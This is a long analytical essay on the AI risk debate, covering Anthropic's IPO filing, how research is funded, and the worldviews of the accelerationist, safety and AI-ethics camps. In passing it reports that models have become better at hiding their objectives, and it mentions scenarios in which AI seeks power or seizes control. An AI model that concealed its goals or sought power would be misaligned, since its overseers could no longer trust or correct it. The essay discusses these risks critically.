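On October 26, 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

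These arrangements weaken the profit motive without removing it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. He also reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. MIRI fears this feedback loop, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to want something that part of the safety camp wants to prevent.

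The filing also devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

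The length of the risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of what the company believes. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the section in the filing of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, runs to 50,400 words, and quantum computers aren't expected to cause human extinction. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a risk that later materialises, but they rarely sue over a disclosed risk that doesn't. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to include even human extinction if someone at the company has mentioned it.

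### Who pays for safety and ethics research

Outside the companies, a few donors with technology fortunes have paid for much of the research on AI safety. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It mainly distributes the wealth of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another is Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype.

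Both men have also invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. In 2025, the press reported that Moskovitz was moving his stake into a nonprofit, which would mean that he no longer profited personally but that charitable money still depended on Anthropic's value. Funders and AI companies also have personal ties. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario then worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, which Karnofsky has since joined.

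A researcher who depends on one of these donors has a reason not to criticise companies close to that donor. But the donors' giving does not always serve their investments. Tallinn has long funded MIRI, whose proposed halt would destroy much of the value of any stake in Anthropic.

AI ethics research relies more on older foundations. DAIR started in 2021 with $3.7 million from donors that included the MacArthur and Ford foundations. In 2025 those two and eight other foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to give people more say in how AI develops. AI ethics research therefore has wealthy backers, as safety research does, although DAIR's starting budget was less than a sixth of what Andreessen alone gave to Leading the Future.

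Technology companies pay for ethics research too. Facebook promised $7.5 million in 2019 for an institute on AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, and Google employed Timnit Gebru, DAIR's founder, to lead research on the ethics of AI. She lost that job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said she had been fired. Either way, the case shows how company money can push ethics research towards milder criticism. Foundations push it the other way if they prefer to fund people who find harm. A university researcher who has built a career on documenting bias also has something to lose if the bias turns out to be small.

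### What an interest does to a speaker's word

Everybody in this dispute has an interest of some kind, so its mere existence cannot settle whom to believe. What matters is how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

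odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance the speaker would assert it if true ÷ chance the speaker would assert it if false)

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. A speaker who gains if people believe it would assert it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The ratio of those probabilities is 1.5, so their assertion raises the odds to 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6, which is a probability of about 14%. A speaker with less reason to say it falsely might assert it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The ratio is then 9, so the odds become 9 to 9, which is a probability of 50%.

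When a speaker stands to gain from a claim, their word is still weak evidence for it. People who learn that the speaker gains often treat the statement as evidence against the claim, but that would be right only if the speaker were more likely to make the claim when it was false.

Silence can be more informative than speech when the speaker would profit from making the claim. The same interested speaker stays quiet with probability 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, so silence divides the odds that the claim is true by four and lowers its probability from 10% to about 3%.

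More speakers strengthen the evidence only if they are independent. Two speakers with a stake in the claim who reached it separately would raise its probability to 20%. If the second is repeating the first, or would profit from the same falsehood in the same way, the probability stays near 14%. A hundred signatures from people with shares in the same few companies may provide little more evidence than one.

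None of these discounts applies to an argument whose premises people can check for themselves. Anyone can recalculate how fast the scores of Anthropic's models have risen on public benchmarks, so rejecting the result because of who presented it would be a genetic fallacy. The discounts still apply to the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Interests also affect which arguments people choose to present. True premises can mislead if the speaker left out inconvenient ones, so people checking an interested party's argument also need to look for what it omits.

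### Whether the warnings are marketing

Some critics hold that AI companies warn of extinction to advertise their product, since a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. They think the companies would issue the warning even if it were false. Safety is part of Anthropic's brand. Lansing observes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (2026) that the company repeats versions of the same statement about the dangers of AI all over its website.

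However, marketing cannot explain where the warnings came from. MIRI was making them long before anyone had a chatbot to sell. Emails from 2015 to 2017, made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, show that its founders privately worried about the dangers of advanced AI when they had no product. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known people who warn of the danger today, do not run companies that sell chatbots. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future would help counter their case for regulation.

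If talk of extinction attracted money, Anthropic would have good reason to emphasise it to investors in its share filing. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and he thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" so as to sound normal. He is himself worried about extinction and may have wanted the filing to say more, but his reading counts against the idea that such warnings attract investors. It also suggests that Anthropic adjusts the strength of its warnings to its audience, which is a reason to trust any one version of them less.

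Anthropic can also point out that its positions have hurt its business. It refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. The Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". A firm that wanted only sales would probably have accepted the government's terms. But the dispute was about surveillance and weapons, so it is better evidence that Anthropic will lose money for a principle than that it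 sincerely fears extinction.

On balance, marketing may explain how loudly and how often the companies warn, but not why people are afraid. Someone convinced by the marketing charge should give little weight to Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% and look to Hinton, Bengio and the arguments themselves.

### Rules that hurt rivals

A related suspicion is that big companies ask for regulation because small rivals could not afford to comply. In another 2023 essay, Andreessen borrowed an old account of American alcohol laws, in which sincere Baptists demanded prohibition and bootleggers profited from it. He compared AI companies that ask for regulation to the bootleggers. Citation Needed notes that critics think Anthropic is promoting policies that would benefit its business.

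Anthropic's record on two California bills fits this theory only in part. As Lansing points out, the company opposed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed SB 53, a far weaker law. A company that wanted high barriers would have preferred the stricter bill. Anthropic softened its opposition to SB 1047 after amendments, though, and Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The heaviest duties in SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they are unlikely to burden start-ups.

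The record fits better with a company that wants rules it can easily meet. A developer that already publishes a safety framework has to do little more when a law makes publication compulsory, while a large competitor without one has to catch up. That advantage is real, but much smaller than a closed market would be. Anthropic's own explanation, in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), is that AI needs "flexible regulation", which a sincere reformer and a company protecting its margins could both want.

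The other side's preferred law deserves the same suspicion. A single federal framework that overrides state laws would spare AI companies the cost of complying with many different ones. It would also cancel the stricter state rules before Congress had shown it would pass anything equivalent. Leading the Future's donors stand to gain from both.

### Investors' optimism

Andreessen's firm invests heavily in AI, so he has a reason to praise the technology whether or not the praise is true. He and Horowitz can answer that the investment proves their sincerity, because people don't put billions into something they expect to fail. They have also been right about demand. Campaign Legal Center puts American AI market revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and reports that by some measures it has passed $100 billion in 2026.

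The reply works for only some of Andreessen's premises. An investment shows that the investor expects profit. It shows much less about whether wages will hold up or whether a superintelligence would be safe, because the shares can rise before either goes wrong. Investors can lose no more money than they put in, while the harm from a catastrophe would fall mostly on other people. Even a sincere investor's bet is therefore weak evidence that the gains outweigh the dangers.

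A donor's interests are also only a rough guide to his opinions. Brockman paid for the campaign against strict state rules, yet in November 2026 he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

### Grants and attention

Safety researchers sometimes suspect that AI ethics scholars attack talk of extinction because it takes grants and headlines away from ethics work. Ethics scholars make the same complaint about safety researchers, and Oldenburg and Papyshev's claim that existential risk draws governance away from present harms is a scholarly version of it. Both sides assume that grants and attention for one camp reduce what the other gets.

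The two fields mostly don't compete for grants. Coefficient Giving and Tallinn fund work on catastrophic risk, while MacArthur and Ford mainly fund work on immediate harms, and it is hard to think of a large grant for which MIRI and DAIR would both be serious candidates. They compete more directly for public attention, but Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found little sign of a trade-off in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments did not test how newspapers choose stories or how committees choose which bills to hear, where limited time could still force a trade-off.

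Ethics scholars have a good answer to the charge of self-interest. Gebru had a well-paid position at one of the world's richest companies, and her criticism helped end it. If she had wanted money and influence above all, she would have done better to stay quiet. Safety researchers who turn down jobs at AI companies can make the same defence.

### When everyone's job depends on the answer

Interests can also keep people from considering a possibility at all, which the calculation does not capture. Inayatullah saw this in a 1990s workshop with senior managers at Southern Cross University in Australia, after the government had cut education funding. At the litany layer, the managers discussed how to change the government's mind, or hoped for the return of the Labor party. At the layer of social causes, they asked where else they could get money. At the worldview layer, they talked about the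 decline of the idea that knowledge is sacred and the rise of the idea that education exists to supply skilled workers for a global market. The last layer required them to rethink the concepts of money and exchange, and they got stuck there.

Inayatullah called the workshop's analysis the "most difficult and least satisfying" of the many he had done. He said this was mainly because money is hard to see in layered terms. He added that it was nearly impossible to get outside an administrative and capitalist way of talking, because the jobs and futures of everyone in the room depended on it. Even so, the managers agreed on a future they preferred, a partly virtual university that kept its core Enlightenment values.

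Another of his cases casts some doubt on the job-based explanation. Academics at the same university had earlier discussed falling enrolments, which also threatened their jobs, yet they reached the fourth layer, where they contrasted the university as a prison with the university as a garden of knowledge. Perhaps budgets are harder to reimagine than classrooms, or perhaps managers are more attached to the existing system than lecturers are. Two workshops are too few to decide between these explanations.

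Inayatullah thought afterwards that spending more time on what-if questions might have worked better with the managers. Each camp in the AI dispute could try asking itself such questions. Anthropic's staff could ask what would happen to the company if governments stopped all training of more powerful models. That is a hard question for a firm that, by Mowshowitz's estimate, has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. MIRI's staff could ask what they would work on if alignment turned out to be easy. DAIR's staff could ask what they would say if a large company built a system without consulting anyone and it clearly improved the lives of the people they speak for.

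## What worldview does each camp argue from?

Each camp would answer such questions according to its worldview, the beliefs its members seldom argue for. Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison of three manifestos is the most systematic attempt so far to describe those beliefs, and the table summarizes their findings.

| | Accelerationist text | Safety text | AI ethics text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Abundance, eventually among the stars | Extinction by default, so survival comes first | Repair and justice, which communities help to design |
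| Social order | Builders deserve their rewards, and market success is a sign of moral merit | Whoever builds superintelligence gains power briefly, then everyone loses | Shared authority, mutual care and redistribution |
| Role of science and technology | The source of progress and the answer to every material problem | Capable of great discoveries, but beyond human control once AI does the research | Political through and through, and sometimes better not built |
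| Who can change the course | Entrepreneurs, if governments leave them alone | Governments acting together | Communities organising from below |

The last row, on legitimacy, is more interesting than the rest, most of which a reader could guess from skimming the three texts. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that MIRI's remedy favours experts and central coordination, Andreessen's favours entrepreneurs, and DAIR's favours the people whom AI research usually leaves out. People who agree on every forecast could therefore still disagree about who has the right to act on it.

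### Is a warning a prophecy?

Oldenburg and Papyshev accuse all three texts of determinism, arguing that each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it recommends. But if people can change the future by adopting a remedy, it isn't fixed, which weakens the accusation.

MIRI thinks extinction from superintelligence is likely but preventable, so its view is not fatalistic. A fatalist would give extinction the same probability with a halt as without one. MIRI's figure of upward of 90% applies to a world without an aggressive policy response, and the last part of *The Problem* explains how such a response could avert the catastrophe. A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is not a fatalist, even if the patient has only a few days to start taking them. The topics of an interview with MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, on the podcast Clearer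 Thinking also suggest that MIRI thinks something can be done. They included lessons about restraint from chemical weapons and germline engineering, and whether resignation is itself part of the danger.

Andreessen ends his manifesto with the physicist David Deutsch's remark that the future is "open, not predetermined". He also complains that the country did not build the thousand nuclear power plants that President Nixon called for in 1973 and wanted by 2000. That complaint would make no sense for a determinist. If bad ideas could stop nuclear power, they could stop AI too, which is presumably why he wrote the manifesto. Oldenburg and Papyshev have a better case for calling him a determinist when they point to his faith that free markets and technology reliably make people better off. But that is a belief about cause and effect, and it leaves open whether people will allow markets to be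 free.

DAIR is furthest from determinism, since it wants to create ways to "refuse, interrogate, and reshape AI systems". Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that DAIR still believes in a fixed course, because it expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist. By that standard, anyone who makes a recommendation is a determinist, because recommending something only makes sense if things would go worse without it.

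Their choice of texts may explain part of the result. They looked for manifesto-style documents, and people write manifestos to say that a turning point has come and readers must act. The same writers would probably have talked less about destiny in a budget submission. The choice also makes each camp look more uniform and more extreme than it is. Many safety researchers put the chance of extinction far below 90%, and many people who want faster AI would not call a delay murder.

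The charge of determinism is partly right, because MIRI and Andreessen each see only one way out. MIRI thinks that even a well-funded crash programme on alignment would fail, because too few experts can tell a safe proposal from a lethal one. Andreessen thinks the precautionary principle is immoral, and his main evidence is nuclear power. Oldenburg and Papyshev also call this pattern "critical juncture logic", which describes it better than "determinism" does, so it is fairer to ask each camp which other remedies its members considered and why they rejected them.

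The two scholars also find determinism in law. Their examples are the European Union's AI Act, which sorts many systems into risk categories in advance, and a 2023 American executive order, which imposed duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, as though danger rose with the amount of computation. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) Neither example is very strong, because the people who wrote these rules evidently didn't think they had foreseen every risk. The Act allows the European Commission to amend its list of high-risk uses, and the order required the Commerce Department to keep updating its threshold.

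Oldenburg and Papyshev propose a pragmatism that judges policies by their observed results. Governments would run pilot schemes, keep public records of incidents, offer redress to people whom AI has harmed, and revise the rules as they learned. One of their models is nuclear safety in the United States, where regulators updated the rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They concede that the comparison may not hold. MIRI expects the first failure with a superintelligence to kill everyone, which would leave nobody to update the rules. Oldenburg and Papyshev leave this question to others, although their proposal depends on the answer, since governments can learn from a failure only if people survive it. Pragmatism is therefore also a worldview, and adopting it means taking a side against MIRI.

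### What accelerationists trust

Andreessen trusts markets because he believes, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that the information an economy depends on is scattered among the people closest to each purchase, and that no central office could ever gather it. Prices make up for this. When a good is scarce, its price rises, entrepreneurs notice and supply more of it, and the price falls again. A seller whom buyers ignore has to change or give up. He therefore calls the market "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence".

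If he is right, nobody can know beforehand which uses of AI will turn out well. A regulator who decides in advance is guessing, with less information than the hospital or software firm that wants to try the system. It would be better to let many people experiment and keep what works. The experimenters don't have to be good people, either. Andreessen borrows the economist David Friedman's observation that people do things for others out of love, for money or under force, and he settles on money because love doesn't extend to strangers and force has a terrible record.

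The same outlook gives growth its moral weight. Andreessen believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", since growth pays for welfare programmes, basic research and defence, while people in a society that stops growing fight over shares of a fixed total. On this view, slowing growth out of caution is never neutral. He wants everyone in the world to use a thousand times as much energy as people in rich countries do now, and he thinks the population could easily reach 50 billion.

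This worldview overlooks harm to people outside a transaction, which matters to both of the other camps. A willing buyer and seller each expect to gain from a trade. But when a police force buys facial-recognition software, a man its officers wrongly arrest is neither the buyer nor the seller. In economic terms, the ethics camp's complaint is about externalities, which are losses like his that the software's price doesn't reflect.

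The safety camp argues that markets can work by trial and error because most errors are small. When a restaurant closes, its customers eat somewhere else. But if one company's error could kill everybody, there would be no chance to try again. Andreessen gives no reason to think that AI's failures will always be as limited as a restaurant closing.

Hayek's point about ignorance also counts against Andreessen's certainty, because if nobody can foresee what an economy will produce, nobody can know that it will be good. Andreessen says he holds what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which means taking people as they are and testing ideas empirically. That modest view of human foresight fits awkwardly with his heroic view of human destiny. He later urges readers to become "technological supermen" and paraphrases the Italian poet Filippo Marinetti's 1909 Futurist manifesto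 to describe technology as a violent assault on the unknown.

The outlook still has active promoters. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) defended technology as a force for growth and abundance, and their firm re-posted the conversation in January 2026. Not all admirers of technology accept the economics. Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, felt pretty certain that people could call him a techno-optimist, but he disagreed with the manifesto's passages on markets and capitalism. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis gives the mildest version of the view, that technology and economic growth can improve people's lives. Hardly anyone in the safety camp would deny that, so this claim can't be what divides the camps.

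### What the safety camp distrusts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, himself a member of the safety camp, has written the most searching account of its worldview. His 2024 essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), which he condensed into a lecture at Stanford that October, mainly examines the thinking of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did most to popularise the fear of misaligned AI.

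Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's outlook "deep atheism". A shallow atheist stops believing that a good God made the universe. A deep atheist also looks for other things that people trust in the same way, such as nature, intelligence and competition, and stops trusting those too.

Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* recounts Yudkowsky's examples of nature's indifference, including wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive and old elephants that starve when their last teeth fall out. After his brother Yehuda died at nineteen, Yudkowsky wrote that he would call such a death evil if any sentient mind had permitted it, but that he did not think any had. One of his examples is doubtful. Yudkowsky said that when a biologist selected beetles for small populations, the adults adapted by eating eggs and larvae. Carlsmith looked up the paper and found that these beetles ate eggs and larvae at lower rates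 than the control group. Yudkowsky may have had a different paper in mind, but people who already expect nature to be cruel can also easily believe a story about its cruelty.

The examples rest on an argument about probability. Of all the possible arrangements of the matter in a room, nearly all are worthless clutter, a few contain happy people, and a few contain people in pain. Someone who knows nothing else about the room should therefore expect clutter. Similarly, the argument goes, a future that nobody steers towards something good will most likely be blank. Carlsmith admits that this is "not at all an airtight argument". It depends on what counts as good, since someone who cares only about avoiding suffering should be content with clutter. It also matters only until there is other evidence. Developers train their models on human writing and try to correct the ones that behave badly,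 so a model's goals are not a random draw from all possible goals. We can't use the clutter argument to tell whether those goals are close enough to human ones, because that depends on the training.

The distrust of minds follows from a view about ethics. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence helps an agent get what it values but does not tell it what to value. A chess program, however good it becomes at chess, will not quit the game to help the poor. So he doesn't expect intelligent aliens to agree with us about right and wrong, although most people expect them to agree with us about mathematics, where both sides would be discovering the same structure. Some philosophers believe instead that moral truths exist independently of anyone's psychology and that reason gives access to them. If so, a sufficiently clever AI might work out that it ought to be kind. But Carlsmith points out that many of these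 philosophers hedge by saying that the AI would know what was right but might not care. An AI that understood morality and ignored it would be as dangerous as one that had never heard of it.

The safety camp's worldview conflicts with the accelerationists' on competition. Andreessen writes, "We believe in competition, because we believe in evolution." Carlsmith explains why a deep atheist would find that sentence alarming. The most powerful competitors win, though they may not be the best in any other sense, and anyone willing to give up some goodness for more power has an advantage. He adds that this holds "in the limit", which matters because ordinary markets have laws against fraud and poisoning customers that remove many of the rewards for being ruthless. So the two camps disagree partly about the factual question of how strong the rules would have to be to restrain companies, or AI systems,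 that are racing one another for enormous power.

If a person can't trust nature, other minds or competition, the remaining option is to take control. Carlsmith uses the Chinese terms *yang* for the urge to act and control and *yin* for letting go, and he thinks deep atheism pushes people hard towards *yang*. The idea of the "fragility of value" adds to this pressure. A libertarian and a utilitarian (who wants the greatest total welfare) may agree about many practical choices today, but if each could rearrange every atom in the universe, they would probably build worlds that the other found worthless. Carlsmith extends this reasoning to close relatives, asking whether a superintelligent version of your mother would create a universe that was, by your standards, no better than one full of paperclips. The safety camp generally speaks as if humanity were a single team, but Carlsmith has not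 yet heard an argument that shows it is.

Carlsmith finds the urge to control frightening in its own right. He argues that the hypothetical AI that turns the world into paperclips does wrong by killing people and stealing from them, whatever it builds afterward, and that a human who seized the universe to fill it with happiness would do the same wrong. He also thinks that shaping the values of future people or AI systems can become a kind of tyranny. The economist Robin Hanson has accused the safety camp of treating AIs as an alien "other" and of wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith rejects parts of this criticism but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

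Carlsmith's remedy comes from liberal societies, which have long experience of conflicting values. In such societies, people may not rearrange a neighbour's garden for greater pleasure because his hobby is dull, but he may not torture people there either. Carlsmith wants similar norms to guide how humans deal with AI systems and with one another. He also wants to avoid naive gentleness, and the series opens with Timothy Treadwell, an environmental activist who tried to live gently among grizzly bears until one ate him. One reader replied to Carlsmith that a plan based on niceness and boundaries would be lovely but that "no such viable plan exists". Norms between people usually hold because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else, but a superintelligence might be strong enough to do so.

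A person could reject all of this philosophy and still fear AI, for example because they find MIRI's argument about training methods convincing. Carlsmith told his Stanford audience that alignment is fundamentally a technical problem, and that religious people, and even solipsists, have reason to object to AI killing everyone. Deep atheism helps explain why Yudkowsky's circle saw the danger early and why control appeals to them as the answer.

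### Who gets to refuse

When the AI ethics camp considers a technology, it first asks who is doing what to whom. The best-known statement of this idea is the political theorist Langdon Winner's 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?". One of his examples was a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed. Only large farms could afford it, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Tens of thousands of farm jobs disappeared. The researchers had worked on the problems that large growers had, and small farmers lost out without anyone plotting against them.

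An accelerationist would point to the tomato harvester's lower costs, since Andreessen counts every fall in prices as a raise for everyone who buys. Winner counted the farms that were lost. Both descriptions are accurate, but one concerns the average gain and the other concerns who made the decision and who lost by it. Choosing between them is a matter of worldview, because more facts about the harvester would not settle which question to ask.

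DAIR applies the same approach to research. It proposes to study the "decision makers and tech elites" who usually escape scrutiny, and insists that people's own experience of a system counts as knowledge. In *Towards truly community-centered research*, which presents its philosophy as a homemade magazine, DAIR asks readers whether they might be researchers themselves. This is surprisingly close to Hayek, since DAIR and Andreessen both believe that people on the spot know things that distant experts miss. They disagree about how those people should make their knowledge count. In a market, people do it by buying or refusing to buy, which gives the most influence to those with the most money and none to the man under arrest. DAIR wants the people on the spot to have a say before anyone builds the system, and the power to reject it.

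*The Feminist Data Manifest-NO*, written by ten scholars including Cifor and Garcia, describes refusal as a way to open up alternative futures and pairs each refusal with a commitment. The first rejects the assumption that data practices carry the same risks for everyone, everywhere, and commits the scholars to acknowledging how past exploitation has left some groups more vulnerable than others. They would find a calculation of lives saved and lives lost incomplete, since it treats the losses as interchangeable.

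Just Tech's *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the Human in the Loop* proposes, more practically, that communities should help design AI systems and have a right to interrupt them before harm spreads. It stresses timing because a correct warning achieves nothing if it comes too late. MIRI's argument for an off switch has the same structure, including the concern about acting too late. However, MIRI would give the switch to governments and an international chain of command, while Just Tech would give it to the people a system affects. But a government may leave a harmful system running because it serves the government's purposes, and a community cannot stop a data centre on another continent.

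The ethics camp also has a problem with the word "community", because neighbours disagree about cameras and members of the same patient group disagree about automated diagnosis. If the majority refuses a system, some of the people it might have helped lose out. If a few activists refuse on everyone's behalf, they hold the kind of unaccountable power they object to in companies. DAIR's answer is to build long relationships instead of sending in researchers merely to collect data. That should help DAIR learn what people want, but it does not settle what to do when they disagree.

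### People who do not fit their camp

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with an essay called "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology had done people far more good than harm and that delay has costs. But he regarded AI as different in kind from earlier inventions, since it might produce a new type of mind, and he put the chance of disaster at around 10%. He named his position d/acc, in which the "d" stands mainly for defensive, though he also had decentralised and democratic in mind. (It plays on e/acc, short for effective accelerationism, the name that many accelerationists use.)

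Buterin argues from the balance between attack and defence. He reasons that people can live freely without a strong ruler to protect them where defence is easy, as in the mountains of Switzerland, but have to choose between chaos and domination where attack is easy. He therefore wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier, such as vaccines, air filtration, secure software and tools for checking claims online. In January 2025 he went further and discussed hardware that would let the world cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, which is not a typical accelerationist proposal. Defensive technologies can be hard to tell from offensive ones, because a system that finds flaws in software helps whichever side uses it first.

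Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but questions many of the measures the safety camp favours. Her 2025 essay, "In search of a dynamist vision for safe superhuman AI", uses a distinction from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel divides people into dynamists, who welcome an open-ended future that emerges from experiment and criticism, and advocates of stasis, who want either to preserve the past or to manage change from the centre. Toner thinks these safety measures lean towards stasis because they would concentrate control over AI in few hands. She wants safety researchers to look for protections that leave room for competition and dissent.

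Postrel is also among the "patron saints" whom Andreessen lists at the end of his manifesto. He and Toner therefore share much of a worldview, but they draw different conclusions from it because Toner believes that some AI failures could be catastrophic and Andreessen gives that possibility no weight. MIRI would presumably answer Toner that dynamism is a good policy only when a civilisation can expect to survive its experiments.

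Safety researchers at AI companies are a third group that does not fit the map well. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said it did not know whether alignment would be easy, hard or close to impossible, so it planned research for all three cases. It also argued that researchers need access to the most advanced models to study them. This approach relies on trial and error, which MIRI rejects because it thinks the decisive test would come only once. Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025, although he thought that technology from companies like it had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. A common defence of such work is that other companies will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have careful people among the leaders. The charge of determinism is stronger against this defence than against MIRI, because the defence works only if no one can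 stop the race.

The labels can mislead in other ways. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, belong to none of the three camps. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's critique of what they call the TESCREAL ideologies treats accelerationists and the safety camp as branches of one movement. A worldview describes a particular author more reliably than it describes everyone who shares that author's label.

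### Views that the map leaves out

All three texts come from organisations or investors based in the United States, but people elsewhere argue about AI too. Oldenburg and Papyshev look briefly at government policy beyond the European Union, Britain and the United States. They find that Brazilian policy treats AI as a precondition of economic development, Russian policy as a strategic asset that reduces dependence on Western platforms, and Chinese policy as a tool for social stability and modernisation under central planning. Official strategies are poor evidence of what a country's people believe, and summaries of them can be too neat. Oldenburg and Papyshev contrast China's approach with talk of speculative existential risk, yet a Chinese standards committee's September 2024 safety framework warned that AI might one day seek power and try to seize control from humans.

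Religion is the most striking omission, given how many people are religious. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence. It is based on the belief that God gave humans their intelligence, and that this intelligence involves a body, relationships with other people and a search for truth. A machine that performs tasks well does not have intelligence in this sense. The note therefore describes AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

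The Vatican shares several of the other camps' worries. Like DAIR, it criticises the concentration of power over AI in a few companies. It also calls for serious attention to the warning that autonomous weapons could lead to machines that threaten humanity's survival. It welcomes advances in medicine and other fields, as Andreessen would. Its deepest fear, which appears in none of the three manifestos, is that people who have lost faith in God may look to AI for the meaning and companionship they lack, and so end up worshipping something humans made. On this view, even an obedient superintelligence that cured every disease could do great harm.

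Carlsmith's essay helps show how this outlook differs from Yudkowsky's. If a perfectly good God is the source of everything, then there is something good beneath whatever happens, even if nobody can see it, and people have a reason to trust. Believers still think they must act. Carlsmith cites the Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who saw humans as both creatures, who must be humble, and creators, who must take responsibility and resist evil. A Christian could therefore support a halt to superintelligence as firmly as MIRI does, while rejecting the belief that humans must control the future because nothing else will look after it.

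The theology does not answer MIRI's argument, because a machine could take over a power grid without having a soul. MIRI, in turn, offers little guidance on what people should still do for themselves once machines can do everything. A single Vatican document cannot represent all of religion, just as a single manifesto cannot represent a whole camp. Buddhists, Muslims and many Catholics would start from different premises.

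Indigenous writers have questioned the assumption, shared by all three camps, that AI is an object for people to own, fear or refuse. In the 2018 essay "Making Kin with the Machines", Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask whether people could treat AI systems as relations, with duties on both sides. Kite notes that in Lakota thought even stones can have an inner life, so the ethics of a computer begins with the ground its metals came from, before anyone has built the machine. Carlsmith also thinks people should already consider how they treat AI systems, but his reason is that such systems may come to matter morally in their own right.

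## Which metaphors carry the arguments, and do they change what people conclude?

People who call an AI system a relation, as Kite and her co-authors do, are already thinking about duties, while people who call it a tool are thinking about what to use it for. The best-known account of why such words matter is *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. They describe a metaphor as a mapping from a familiar domain to a less familiar one, in which speakers carry over the relations between things as well as the words for them. People who talk about an economic "storm" map the weather onto the economy, and since nobody can stop a storm, the sensible response to a recession is to take shelter. If they talk instead about a "debt virus" and an "injection" of money, they map illness onto the economy, and it makes sense to ask the government for a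 cure.

Lakoff and Johnson also held that people think in such mappings, so their words only reveal how they already think. Psychologists have tested this claim. Every mapping is partial. People who speak of a debt virus don't expect debt to cause a fever, for example. An argument goes wrong when someone relies on a part of the mapping that doesn't hold.

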